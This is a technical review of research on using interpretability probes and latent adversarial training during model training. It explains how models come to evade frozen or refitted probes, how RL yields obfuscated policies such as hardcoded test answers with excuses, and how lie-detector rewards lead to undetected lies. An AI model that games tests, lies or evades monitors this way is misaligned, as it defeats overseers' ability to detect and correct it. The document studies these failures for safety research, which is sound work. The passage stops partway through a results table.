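Suppose harmful BeaverTails text scores +2 and harmless text −2 under a freshly refitted probe. The model's own answers to harmful requests also score +2, and the loss penalizes answers that score above −1. If the model starts writing harmless answers, they score −2 and incur no penalty. The BeaverTails scores haven't changed, so the AUROC hasn't either. Under a frozen probe, every score falls by 3 and the AUROC again stays the same, but the model's answers are as harmful as before.

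This account follows from the set-up, but the team did not test it directly. It also doesn't explain why gradient steps on activations changed the model's text, since the gradient doesn't specify which words to choose. The model's dessert recipe offers a small check. A fresh probe rated it benign on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so the model still represented the harmful concept while writing about something else.

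Decodability alone does not show whether the training worked. Determining that requires examining what the model writes. A probe applied to the model's new answers would at least measure the right text, but labeling those answers would still require reading them.

The result partly supports a prediction that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made during a wider dispute over whether developers should train on internals. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026), he argued that regularly retraining the probe would be more worrying than keeping it frozen. He expected that a new probe would probably still work after training against a frozen one, whereas repeated retraining would push the model to become hard to probe at all. A new probe did still work after training against a frozen one, but repeated retraining did not make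 the model hard to probe, at least within 50 steps.

There are hints that longer training could still confirm Nanda's claim, which was about what would happen eventually. Each AUROC figure is the best over all layers, so a single readable layer is enough to keep it high. When the team refitted a probe at each layer separately, harmfulness remained easy to read at almost every layer, but some later layers became harder to read in the retrained regime.

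### Toxicity: a penalty and a ranking

Wehner and Fritz used probes in two ways to make a model less toxic, and the choice of method affected the results. The model was Gemma-3-1B, which had no safety training. The probes took as input the average activation over an answer at layer 20, and the labels came from a separate text classifier.

The supervised version fine-tuned the model on 10,000 online comments and added a frozen probe's probability of toxicity to the loss. Training on such data makes a model more toxic, and the penalty was supposed to limit the increase. On 100 test prompts, the share of toxic answers rose from 0.22 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.35 with it, a difference of three answers. Increasing the penalty's weight didn't reliably help either. With the average of ten probes as the penalty, the shares at four increasing weights from 1 to 1,000 were 0.36, 0.42, 0.39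 and 0.38.

Wehner and Fritz believe that fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores but kept toxic and non-toxic examples in the same order, so a lower threshold would restore most of the accuracy. That is a translation along the probe's direction. They did not report the average scores, so this is an inference, but the AUROC figures fit. A pure translation would leave the frozen probe's AUROC unchanged, because shifting scores of +2 and −2 to −1 and −5 preserves their order. The frozen probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the model trained without a penalty, so the order had changed only a little. A retrained probe reached 0.973.

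In the preference version, the untrained model wrote five answers to each prompt. The probe picked the least and most toxic answers, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. Toxicity fell from 0.23 to 0.14 with one probe and to 0.15 with ten. It fell further, to 0.11, when the text classifier picked the answers.

Here the probe's own AUROC stayed at 0.977 or higher. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features that distinguish the two answers because they help it learn the preferences. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored the answers only once, before training, and the loss then depended only on output probabilities, so moving the activations to evade the probe would not have lowered the loss. The method is therefore output-level training with labels that come from activations.

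The simpler reason doesn't explain another of their results. After DPO with the text classifier, which never involved a probe, a retrained probe scored only 0.770, compared with 0.926 after DPO with one probe. This could mean that toxicity can become harder to read without any training against a detector. But the difference may not be real, because all the results come from a single run that they describe as noisy, and a model that gives toxic answers 11 percent of the time supplies few positive examples for the test.

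### Ten probes at once

In the supervised experiment, toxicity was 0.35 whether the model was trained against one probe or ten different ones. A reason to use several is that activations that shift enough to evade one probe might still trigger another.

The geometry of the probes may explain this. Take ten probe directions of length 1 and suppose every pair has a cosine of 0.25, the average that Wehner and Fritz measured. The sum of the ten has a length of √(10 + 90 × 0.25), or about 5.7, and its inner product with each probe is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25. A shift of length 1 in the opposite direction to this sum lowers every score by 3.25/5.7, or about 0.57. A single shift of length 5.3 therefore lowers all ten scores by about 3, and it is less than twice as long as the shift of 3 needed for one probe. Averaging the probes, cycling through them or choosing one at random changes how training proceeds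 but doesn't rule out this solution.

The ten probes did help after DPO, where a retrained probe reached 0.992 instead of 0.926. But retraining a single probe recovered most of the accuracy in both versions, and Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary for detecting toxicity after training when retraining is possible. For use during training, the harmfulness experiments suggest that one refitted probe is more useful than any number of frozen ones.

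### Scoring activations that training cannot move

An earlier experiment avoided the problem, mostly because it changed no weights. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Reward models, which score answers for use in training, often favour it. They trained a probe on a reward model's activations and subtracted its sycophancy score S from the reward R:

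R̂ = R − λS

They then had a language model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest R̂. To measure sycophancy, they asked for feedback on poems the user claimed to like or dislike, and compared how often each claim made the feedback more positive. As the number of answers increased, the gap widened with the plain reward from UltraRM but narrowed with the corrected reward.

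The experiment shows less than Wehner and Fritz claim when they cite it as evidence that a probe penalty during training can reduce sycophancy. Selecting among finished answers does not change either model, so the activations cannot shift in ways the probe misses. The score can improve only through an answer that the probe rates as less sycophantic, and 32 ordinary answers are unlikely to include one that merely fools the probe.

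The same protection is possible during training if the probe runs on a different model's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used this approach to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. The model had to retract or correct claims that a probe had flagged, and other probes scored its attempts using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text. Training could change what the model wrote, but not how the frozen copy represented a given text.

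The full system produced 58 percent fewer false claims. Most of that reduction came from the probes flagging claims and the corrections appearing in the text, and only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before, so the reduction did not come from saying less.

Prasad and colleagues also ran the grading probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy, so the probes still ranked the corrections usefully. This is expected, because the model would have earned no reward for changing its activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, which they tried to prevent by also rewarding legible and relevant answers. They concluded that learning the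 behaviour had been easier than evading the probe, though they think more optimisation could change that.

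## Deception probes in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning against a frozen harmfulness probe failed because training could differentiate through the probe and shift the activations it read. Reinforcement learning can use a probe without differentiating through it. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. If a deception probe contributes to the score, the model can still raise its score without becoming honest, but mainly by changing what it writes.

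### A probe score in the loss and in the reward

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, T(y) the reward for the task and s(y) the probe's deception score. With the reward R(y) = T(y) − λs(y), the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the model's weights is

∇E[R] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

The term with log π changes how probable each answer is. The term E[∇R(y)] matters only if the reward depends on the weights, as it does when the probe is applied to the activations of the model being trained. It then equals −λE[∇s(y)], and following it would change the activations to lower the probe's score, as a probe loss does. Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, leave this term out and treat the reward as constant with respect to the weights. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Obfuscation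 Atlas* that such methods therefore put no direct pressure on a model to represent the same text differently.

Suppose a model writes two answers to a programming task. One cheats, with a task reward of 1 and a probe score of 0.9, and the other is honest, with a task reward of 0.8 and a probe score of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the total rewards are 0.55 and 0.75. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, compares each reward with the group average, here 0.65, so the cheating answer is 0.1 below average and the honest one 0.1 above. If a translation of the activations had lowered both probe scores by 0.1, both rewards and the average would rise by 0.05, and these differences would stay the same. Training therefore does not reinforce the translation, because all the answers in a group come from the same weights and GRPO never compares two ways of representing one answer.

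Activations can still change as a by-product, since the same weights determine both the text and the activations. If the activations for some kind of cheating happen to drift to where the probe gives a low score, the penalty on that cheating disappears and training reinforces it.

### Four ways the training can end

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a coding environment where the model learns to cheat without being asked to. The model has to write a Python function and can see the test case used to score it. It can either solve the problem or hardcode the answer by writing a function that just returns what the test expects. A penalty on long outputs makes hardcoding the best strategy.

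Four outcomes are possible when the reward includes a deception probe. Running the probe on the same text in both the original and the trained model helps to tell them apart:

| Outcome | What the model writes | Score on the original model | Score on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A real solution | Low | Low |
| Openly deceptive | A hardcoded answer | High | High |
| Obfuscated activations | A hardcoded answer | High | Low |
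| Obfuscated policy | A hardcoded answer in text that the probe misses | Low | Low |

Only obfuscated activations involve the changes in geometry that a probe loss produces. An obfuscated policy gets the same two scores as an honest one, so telling the two policies apart requires checking the code.

### Drift without a penalty

After training in this environment, deception probes fitted to other kinds of deception became much worse at detecting hardcoded answers, with AUROC falling from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The feature also drifted away from the probes in a control run with the detector penalty set to zero, and adding a penalty did not increase the drift. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore enough to cause it.

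The general deception probes did badly whether the researchers fitted them before or after the training. A rotation of the whole activation space would not explain this, because a probe fitted afterward would follow the rotation. A new probe fitted to hardcoding itself reached an AUROC of 1.00. Suppose deception in general lies along the first coordinate, and training moves hardcoded answers from (3, 4) to (0, 5). A probe fitted to other examples of deception then reads 0 on those answers, even if fitted after training, while a probe fitted to hardcoded answers can use the second coordinate. In this example, hardcoding has moved away from the direction for deception, which may not have moved at all.

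The model may also have come to treat hardcoding as acceptable. The share of its responses endorsing hardcoding rose from 10–40 percent before training to 45–65 percent afterwards. If so, a deception probe that gives hardcoding a low score correctly reflects the model's internal state, and the developer's problem is that the model no longer represents hardcoding as deceptive. The new probe's perfect score does not show whether this has happened, because hardcoded functions look different from real solutions and a probe fitted to them may detect only that difference.

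A penalty may still add to the drift. In a separate experiment on reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developer did not intend), training without a probe changed a model's answers to 4 of 20 quiz questions on the subject, while training with a probe penalty changed 8. This is probably because the penalty led the model to write sneakier answers, and training on those answers changed it more. If so, the extra change still came from the text, but the probe indirectly caused it.

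The amount of drift also varies greatly between training runs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had hardly changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original models, which is an angle of at most about one degree. In contrast, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Realigning those probes let them read the information stored in the model again.

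### What the penalty does change

The detector penalty changed what the models wrote. Some learned to justify the cheating, for instance by describing a hardcoded answer as a sensible engineering decision. Others put the hardcoded answer in the part the tests grade and then openly admitted it was a hack, and others filled the context with noise. By the end of training, these answers often scored lower on the probe than honest ones.

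Taufeeque and colleagues found that a larger detector penalty and stronger KL regularisation both made honest outcomes more likely. KL regularisation, like the KL anchor, penalises moving away from a reference model, here by lowering the reward. In all four models studied, when both were high enough, honest models passed all the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat.

In the earlier example, the honest answer's reward was 0.75. If the model learns to add a justification that lowers the cheating answer's probe score from 0.9 to 0.2, the cheating answer's reward becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, which is higher. Raising λ above 2 would give the honest answer the higher reward again. But if the justification lowers the score to 0.05, below the honest answer's 0.1, no value of λ will help, because raising λ then reduces the honest answer's reward more than the cheating answer's. KL regularisation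 can still help, since the original model would rarely have written either the hardcoded function or a convoluted excuse for it.

Refitting the probe during training made little difference to how often the models were honest, whereas refitting the harmfulness probe determined whether training succeeded. The results differ because a refitted probe can follow activations that training has moved away from it, but refitting doesn't make a misleading justification easier to detect.

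A probe's design affects how easily a model can evade it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) introduces three environments in which the small model Qwen3-4B cheats: a coding task, where it overwrites tests; medical conversations, where it flatters users; and biography writing. It reports that probes reading only the last token, or the average over all tokens, were easy to evade as answers grew longer. Averaging dilutes a short suspicious passage in a long answer. For example, if 20 suspicious tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.25 for one of 400. The researchers switched to a probe with an attention step, which learns how much weight to give each token, so that a short suspicious passage still counts in a long answer.

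An imperfect probe may be enough to prevent cheating when honest solutions are easy to find. In an experiment with the same model and a similar coding task, ordinary training led the model to overwrite the tests in 79 percent of its evaluation answers. A penalty from a probe that was only about 80 percent accurate eliminated the cheating in every run. The probe did better than a monitor that used the true labels with errors added to lower its accuracy to 90 percent. A minority of the runs still showed signs of evasion.

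Researchers have also shown that models can learn to evade activation monitors when training rewards them for it, so a model may learn to evade a monitor even without a direct gradient through it.

### Lie detectors that only label the data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, use the probe less directly. They study what happens when it serves as a lie detector for cheap human raters, who prefer a pleasing lie if they don't notice it. Their dataset contains about 65,000 conversations in which the model has been given some facts, such as a record of an app showing unsuitable content to children. Each conversation has a truthful and a deceptive answer to a question about those facts.

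Training went as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe to the original model's activations at the final token of each answer, using 5 percent of the data with reliable labels.
2. Run it on the remaining answers. A truthful answer is worth 1 point, a lie that the probe catches −1 and a lie that it misses 2.
3. Turn the points into simulated choices between the two answers. A missed lie beats the truth about 73 percent of the time. By the formula in the paper, a caught lie beats it about 12 percent of the time, although the text gives 5 percent.
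4. Train the model on these choices, either with DPO on the fixed pairs or with GRPO on new answers. For GRPO, a separate reward model first learns to predict the choices.

The probe never reads the activations of the model in training, so any evasion has to be in the text.

How often the trained model lied depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. With a detector that caught 95 percent, GRPO produced a model that lied in 8 percent of its answers, compared with 22 percent for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a detector that caught 57 percent, the model lied in 93 percent of its answers, and almost all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold. The shift from deception to honesty was abrupt and occurred at a detection rate of roughly 70 percent.

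That threshold is evidence that the model learned which lies the detector misses. If the detector catches a share t of lies regardless of how the model words them, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average, which is more than the truth earns only if t is below one third. A model that could not tell a safe lie from a risky one should therefore have become honest at a detection rate of 57 percent. Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model that learned from the points instead of the choices. It distinguished caught lies from missed ones more easily, and GRPO then needed a detection rate about 15 percentage points higher to produce honest models.

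DPO was much safer. With a detector that caught 82 percent of lies, the model lied 15 percent of the time, and the rate stayed below 25 percent at realistic levels of detection. DPO trains on fixed preference pairs, so the model can't try different lies and find out which ones score well. It learns the overall preference for lies in the data, but little about how to word them.

KL regularisation mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70 percent, GRPO models with a KL coefficient β below 0.05 told undetected lies in about 90 percent of their answers, and this share fell towards zero as β rose. At about 90 percent detection, β had much less effect. The KL penalty can outweigh the reward for lying. If the reference model would write an evasive answer once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model writes it half the time, the KL term subtracts β × ln(500), or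 about 6.2β, from the reward for each such answer. An undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, which exceeds the penalty of 0.62 points at β = 0.1 but not the penalty of 1.24 points at β = 0.2.

Very weak regularisation also made the evasion easy to see. At β = 0.001, every answer followed one template, which opened with a bracketed note about responding with caution and continued with vague "initial reports". Many undetected lies also scored higher on the detector than truthful answers, though still below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

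In this experiment, accepting false alarms on 1 percent of truthful answers instead of 0.1 percent raised the detection rate from about 68 to 91 percent. But the probe was tested on the same kind of conversation it had learned from, and on a model already trained to be honest. In normal use, a detector would face lies unlike those in its training data. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of frontier reasoning models would accept such strong KL regularisation, because current training methods use ever smaller values of β.

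### A frozen copy as the reader

*Features as Rewards*, the project on reducing false claims, puts the probe back in the reward but runs it on a frozen copy of the original model. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, says it did this so that the model in training would not learn to evade the probes. In the formula above, s(y) then depends only on the text, so E[∇R(y)] is exactly zero and omitting it doesn't change the gradient. Accidental drift in the trained model can't affect the reward either.

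Separate probes grade the model's retractions and its corrections. Prasad and colleagues expected retractions to be easier to learn, so they adjusted the reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40.

Low cost is a large part of the probes' appeal. Grading the first 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. The probes also did better than asking Gemma, the model being trained, to grade its own corrections. When each method chose the best of 256 attempts, the probes' choices resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the false claims.

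The 58 percent reduction in false claims depended on inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. Without that, the trained model's reduction was 31 percent, about the same as the untrained model's with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. On the trained model's activations, 85 percent of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56 percent of all false claims. Prasad and colleagues do not give the same figures for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether drift contributed to the misses.

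A frozen probe can also cancel rewards instead of adjusting them. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses one to discourage reasoning that continues for show after the model could already answer correctly. To label the steps, the researchers interrupt the reasoning at successive points and make the model answer. Every step after the first point that yields the correct answer counts as unnecessary, and a probe learns to recognise such steps from the activations of a frozen base model. During training, the same frozen model processes each new solution, and the probe's output determines whether the solution keeps its reward for being correct or gets zero.

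### Whether to train on internals at all

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether developers should use interpretability in training. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the best-known case against it in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method. In his view, training on the techniques developers use to detect misbehaviour teaches the model to defeat them, so they fail when developers most need them.

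OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. The penalty reduced cheating at first, but with further training the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. This is the written equivalent of an obfuscated policy. No gradients passed through the monitor during training, so the result shows that a model can have an incentive to evade a monitor even without a direct gradient from it.

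Mowshowitz extends the rule to indirect pressure. If developers use a monitor to find faults and then repair the training environment, they may still select for faults that the monitor misses. He thinks this is very hard to avoid, but OpenAI had not yet found evidence of it.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the rule for language models but thinks it need not apply to every design. In his account of the brain, reward changes what a person wants, while a separate process that learns from prediction errors shapes what the person believes. An interpretability tool that read only the beliefs could therefore inform the reward without the reward putting training pressure on those beliefs. He later added a correction, that reward will still reinforce a plan to deceive without being detected if one comes up by chance.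 Language models have no such separation, but the correction describes quite well how obfuscated policies arise in them.

The debate intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire set out a plan for "intentional design", in which developers use interpretability to see what a model would learn from its data and change what it learns. Critics objected that the field needs interpretability tools for auditing. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda replied that the research is worthwhile even if the methods turn out to be unsuitable for frontier models. He argued that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Some properties may also be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a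 test.

Nanda distinguishes between two uses of a probe that the rule treats alike. Differentiating through the probe gives training precise information about how to break it, while including the probe's score in the reward does not. He also argues that an intervention doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, so the intervention only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn. Stating known facts and admitting ignorance about others is presumably easy to learn, which may be why the probes in *Features as Rewards* kept working. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, by contrast, an undetected lie always earned the highest possible reward.

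Several commenters on the post were not persuaded. One argued that evasion learned through reinforcement learning could be worse. In this commenter's view, differentiating through a probe probably breaks only that probe, but a model that learns to keep its thinking from triggering one probe may evade others too. Another worried that if training on a probe appears to solve reward hacking, companies will probably adopt it unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda replied that such a demonstration would be easy to produce and that finding out how dangerous the methods are should be a priority. He added that many kinds of detector can be built from a model's internals, and that breaking one need not break the rest.

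Drift complicates the case for keeping probes out of training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' control runs, the deception probes lost most of their ability to detect hardcoding even though they did not affect the reward. A developer who follows Mowshowitz's rule would therefore have to recheck the probes after each round of training, using examples of the misconduct that training may have encouraged.

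## Latent adversarial training and the size of the perturbation

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes a model's activations, whereas probes only read them. Each training step finds a vector that makes the model misbehave when added to its activations, then trains the model to behave well with that vector added. The loss depends on the model's answers, so there is no detector to evade. However, developers limit the vector's length, so a model can reduce the vector's effect by making its own activations longer.

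### The search and the update

Developers usually look for failures by trying inputs that might trigger them, and they miss some. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, suggested that failures such as backdoors may be easier to trigger from inside the model, without knowing the input that sets them off. They were not trying to protect models from attackers who can edit activations. Their objective is

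min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y)

Here f is the part of the model up to the chosen layer, g is the rest, x is a prompt and y is the desired answer. The inner maximum is over vectors δ with a norm of at most ε, and the outer minimum is over the model's weights θ.

In this version, the search looks for anything that makes the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target, such as a particular harmful answer. One step of their training against jailbreaks goes as follows:

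1. Take a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r.
2. Add δ to the activations of the request's tokens and compute the attack loss, −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)).
3. Adjust δ to lower this loss. If its norm exceeds ε, shrink it back to ε, so that with a bound of 5, (6, 8) becomes (3, 4). Repeat several times.
4. Hold δ fixed and update the model to lower the defence loss, −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)).
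5. On harmless conversations, without any perturbation, add either a KL anchor or an ordinary fine-tuning loss.

The search runs against the current model each time, so it can follow a feature that rotates, much as a refitted probe can.

### Outgrowing the bound

Suppose training multiplies an activation h by c. The next layer normalises its input, which removes any common factor, so

normalise(c·h + δ) = normalise(h + δ/c)

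The attack then has the same effect as one with a vector c times shorter. If the activation has a norm of 100 and the perturbation's norm is capped at 10, the perturbation can be at most 10 percent as long as the activation and can rotate it by at most 5.7 degrees. If the activation's norm grows fivefold, to 500, the same cap limits the perturbation to 2 percent of the activation's length and the rotation to 1.1 degrees.

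This growth can go unpenalized, because scaling the whole residual stream by c leaves the unperturbed model's output unchanged and a KL anchor on harmless text at zero. A perturbation δ then has exactly the effect on the scaled model that δ/c had on the original, so the scaled model's worst loss within the bound ε equals the original's worst loss within ε/c. As c grows, this approaches the loss without an attack, even though the model has learned nothing about resisting one.

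Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, worked out that a small perturbation in an image classifier increases the loss by roughly the bound on the perturbation's size times the norm of the loss gradient at the perturbed layer. Multiplying the activations by c divides that gradient by c, so making them 1 percent larger reduces the increase in loss by about 1 percent. Training can also reduce it by making the model less sensitive to perturbations, which is the intended solution.

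Park and Lee found smaller gradients at the perturbed layers after training. Longer activation vectors could explain this in the hidden layers, but not at the input, where the gradient also shrank even though the pixel values can't grow.

Making activations larger protects against a perturbation of fixed size only if they grow in the direction the perturbation targets. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation is positive, and a harmful request produces (3, 4). Adding (−4, 0) gives (−1, 4), and the model complies. If training adds a long vector in another direction, as RMU does, the activation becomes (3, 4, 100), but the same attack changes it to (−1, 4, 100), and the model still complies. If training instead multiplies the activation by five, the attack changes (15, 20) to (11, 20), and the model refuses.

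Larger activations don't protect against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak acts through the text and its effect on the activations grows with them. If a jailbreak prompt lowers the first coordinate from 3 to −1 in the original model, the same prompt lowers it from 15 to −5 in a model whose activations are five times larger. The enlarged model would look robust to the perturbations used in training but comply with the same jailbreaks as before.

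Setting the bound as a share of the current activation norm removes the advantage of increasing that norm. At 10 percent, the bound is 10 for a norm of 100 and 50 for a norm of 500, so the attack is equally strong after normalisation. When h grows by a factor of c, δ does too, and δ/c covers the same range as before. The norm must be measured on the current model, because 10 percent of the original model's norm is a fixed bound.

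Setting the perturbation bound to 10 percent of the average activation norm in a batch only partly prevents a model from weakening the perturbation by enlarging its activations. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and only their activations grow, from a norm of 100 to 500, while the rest stay at 100. The average is then 300 and the bound is 30, which is only 6 percent of the norm of a harmful activation.

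### Normalised word embeddings

The problem is older than LAT. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed the word embeddings of a recurrent network to make it generalise better. They noted that the network could make the perturbations insignificant by learning embeddings with very large norms, which they called a "pathological solution". The network could do this without a normalisation layer, by multiplying the embeddings by c and dividing the weights applied to them by c.

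To prevent this, they replaced each embedding v with

(v − E(v)) / √Var(v)

where the mean and variance weight each word by its frequency. If a coordinate is 3, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, its normalised value is 1. Multiplying all embeddings by five gives 15, 5 and 10, and the normalised value is still 1. A rare word could still grow on its own, since it hardly affects the variance.

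Normalisation alone made little difference to accuracy. On movie reviews, the classifier's error was 7.39 percent with it and 7.33 percent without, and the best adversarial method lowered the error to 5.91 percent. Miyato and colleagues prevented the pathological solution, so their results do not show how far the embeddings would otherwise have grown.

Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, repeated the warning and the remedy. They also made the bound grow with the length of the input. Joining a sentence's normalised embeddings gives a vector of D numbers with a typical norm of √D, and they set the bound at α√D, with α at 1 or 5 percent.

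*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the same kind of perturbation to pretrained transformers but did not require the precaution of normalising the embeddings. It raised BERT's average score on a set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4.

### Fixed bounds in language models

Casper and colleagues used both fixed and scaled bounds. For text generation, they perturbed layer 4 of Llama-2-7B-chat and repeated the training with different values of ε. They also clipped each perturbed activation to the range of values in the current batch, but this range widens as activations grow, so clipping does not stop the shortcut.

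In their scaled version, they multiplied each coordinate of δ by that coordinate's standard deviation in the batch, so the attack could change a coordinate more if it normally varies more. This should also block uniform growth, since multiplying all activations by five multiplies the standard deviations by five. They found no clear difference between the two versions and pooled them in their main results. In a separate comparison of layers in a text classifier, they made the layers comparable by setting the bound to a fixed share of the activation norm in each batch, and found that layer 3 of 24 worked best.

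Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own fixed bound, and chose the bounds by trial and error. When training a model to forget the Harry Potter books, they tried a version that used principal component analysis to allow larger perturbations along directions in which activations vary more.

Unlearning was weaker with scaling. When the prompt contained a summary of the books, the model's familiarity score was 0.119 with scaling, compared with 0.039 with the fixed bound and 0.575 before unlearning. But adding LAT to the unlearning method raised the score on MMLU, a test of general ability, from 43.2 to 44.0 percent with scaling, while lowering it from 45.6 to 43.9 percent with the fixed bound. The scaled version also trained low-rank adapters, so scaling may not account for all of the difference.

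Fixed bounds are still common. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which uses LAT to make models less sensitive to rephrased prompts, describes a limit on the ordinary norm as the usual choice. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes LAT among its comparison methods, with 16 rounds of search and 500 training steps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 8 rounds, 60 training steps and a KL anchor to stop a model from leaking information.

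| Source | Target of the perturbation | Bound | Could growth weaken the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | Normalised word embeddings | Fixed | Only for individual words |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Normalised embeddings | 1 or 5 percent of the typical norm | Only for individual words |
| Zhu and colleagues | Unnormalised embeddings | Fixed | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues, main runs | One hidden layer | Fixed, or scaled by standard deviations | Yes, if fixed |
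| Casper and colleagues, layer comparison | One hidden layer | Share of the norm in each batch | Only if growth is uneven |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, main runs | Four layers, in the jailbreak and backdoor experiments | Fixed for each layer | Yes |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embeddings and three layers | 6.0 | Yes |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Latent activations | 2.0 | Yes |

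A bound of 6.0 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations are. Casper and colleagues list as a limitation of LAT that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

### A derived risk, not a measured one

Nobody seems to have published activation norms from before and after LAT in a language model. Norm inflation under LAT is therefore a mathematical prediction, whereas Zou and colleagues observed norms growing in circuit-broken models.

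The indirect evidence suggests that inflation is at most part of what happens. If inflation had greatly weakened the fixed-bound attacks, Casper and colleagues should have found those runs less robust than the scaled ones. They could have missed a small effect, because they varied ε between runs and the scaling also changed the shape of the perturbation.

The text attacks are better evidence, because uniformly larger activations don't help against them. Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training of Llama-3-8B with a version that added LAT and embedding perturbations. When the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the attack success rate was 48.8 percent for the original model, 13.5 percent after refusal training and 6.8 percent after training with the added perturbations. For PAIR, which rewrites requests, the rates were 8.9, 14.3 and 3.3 percent. Something other than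 the length of the activations must have changed, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding perturbations.

They also combined LAT with RMU and found that attacks two layers before the RMU layer needed a smaller bound, because a larger one prevented the model from unlearning. If the model could easily make its activations large relative to the perturbation, it should have been able to unlearn under the larger bound. But RMU's target has a fixed length (6.5 in these runs), which probably limits the growth of activations in a way that ordinary LAT does not.

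Low-rank adapters may also restrain growth, because scaling up a whole weight matrix usually requires a high-rank change, as a general rotation does. An adapter could still amplify the few directions that matter most for refusal, which may be enough.

### How LAT changes the encoding of refusal

A model could also satisfy the loss by carrying the decision to refuse in activations that the perturbation doesn't reach. Suppose the search perturbs only the request's tokens, and only after layer 8. Attention in layers 1 to 8 can move information from the request to the answer's tokens before the perturbation is applied, so the decision could be carried there. This is inferred from the set-up, and no experiment has shown a model doing it. Perturbing the embeddings as well would leave no unperturbed copy of the request for attention to use.

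Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared how refusal is represented in the original Llama-2-7B-chat and in two fine-tuned versions, one trained with LAT at layer 4 and the other with perturbed embeddings. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they subtracted the harmless instruction's activation from the harmful one's. They then used singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the variation in these differences each explained.

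In the LAT model, the first direction explained 54 percent of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless instructions, and the second explained 20 percent. The figures were 49 and 5 percent for the original model, and 44 and 5 percent for the model with perturbed embeddings. LAT therefore concentrated more of the difference in two directions, mostly by increasing the second direction's share. These percentages are shares of a total, so they don't show whether the activations grew.

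Abbas and colleagues then estimated one refusal direction for each model, from the difference in mean activations at layer 14, and ablated it at every layer. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused:

| Model | Its own direction ablated | The original model's direction ablated | The LAT model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
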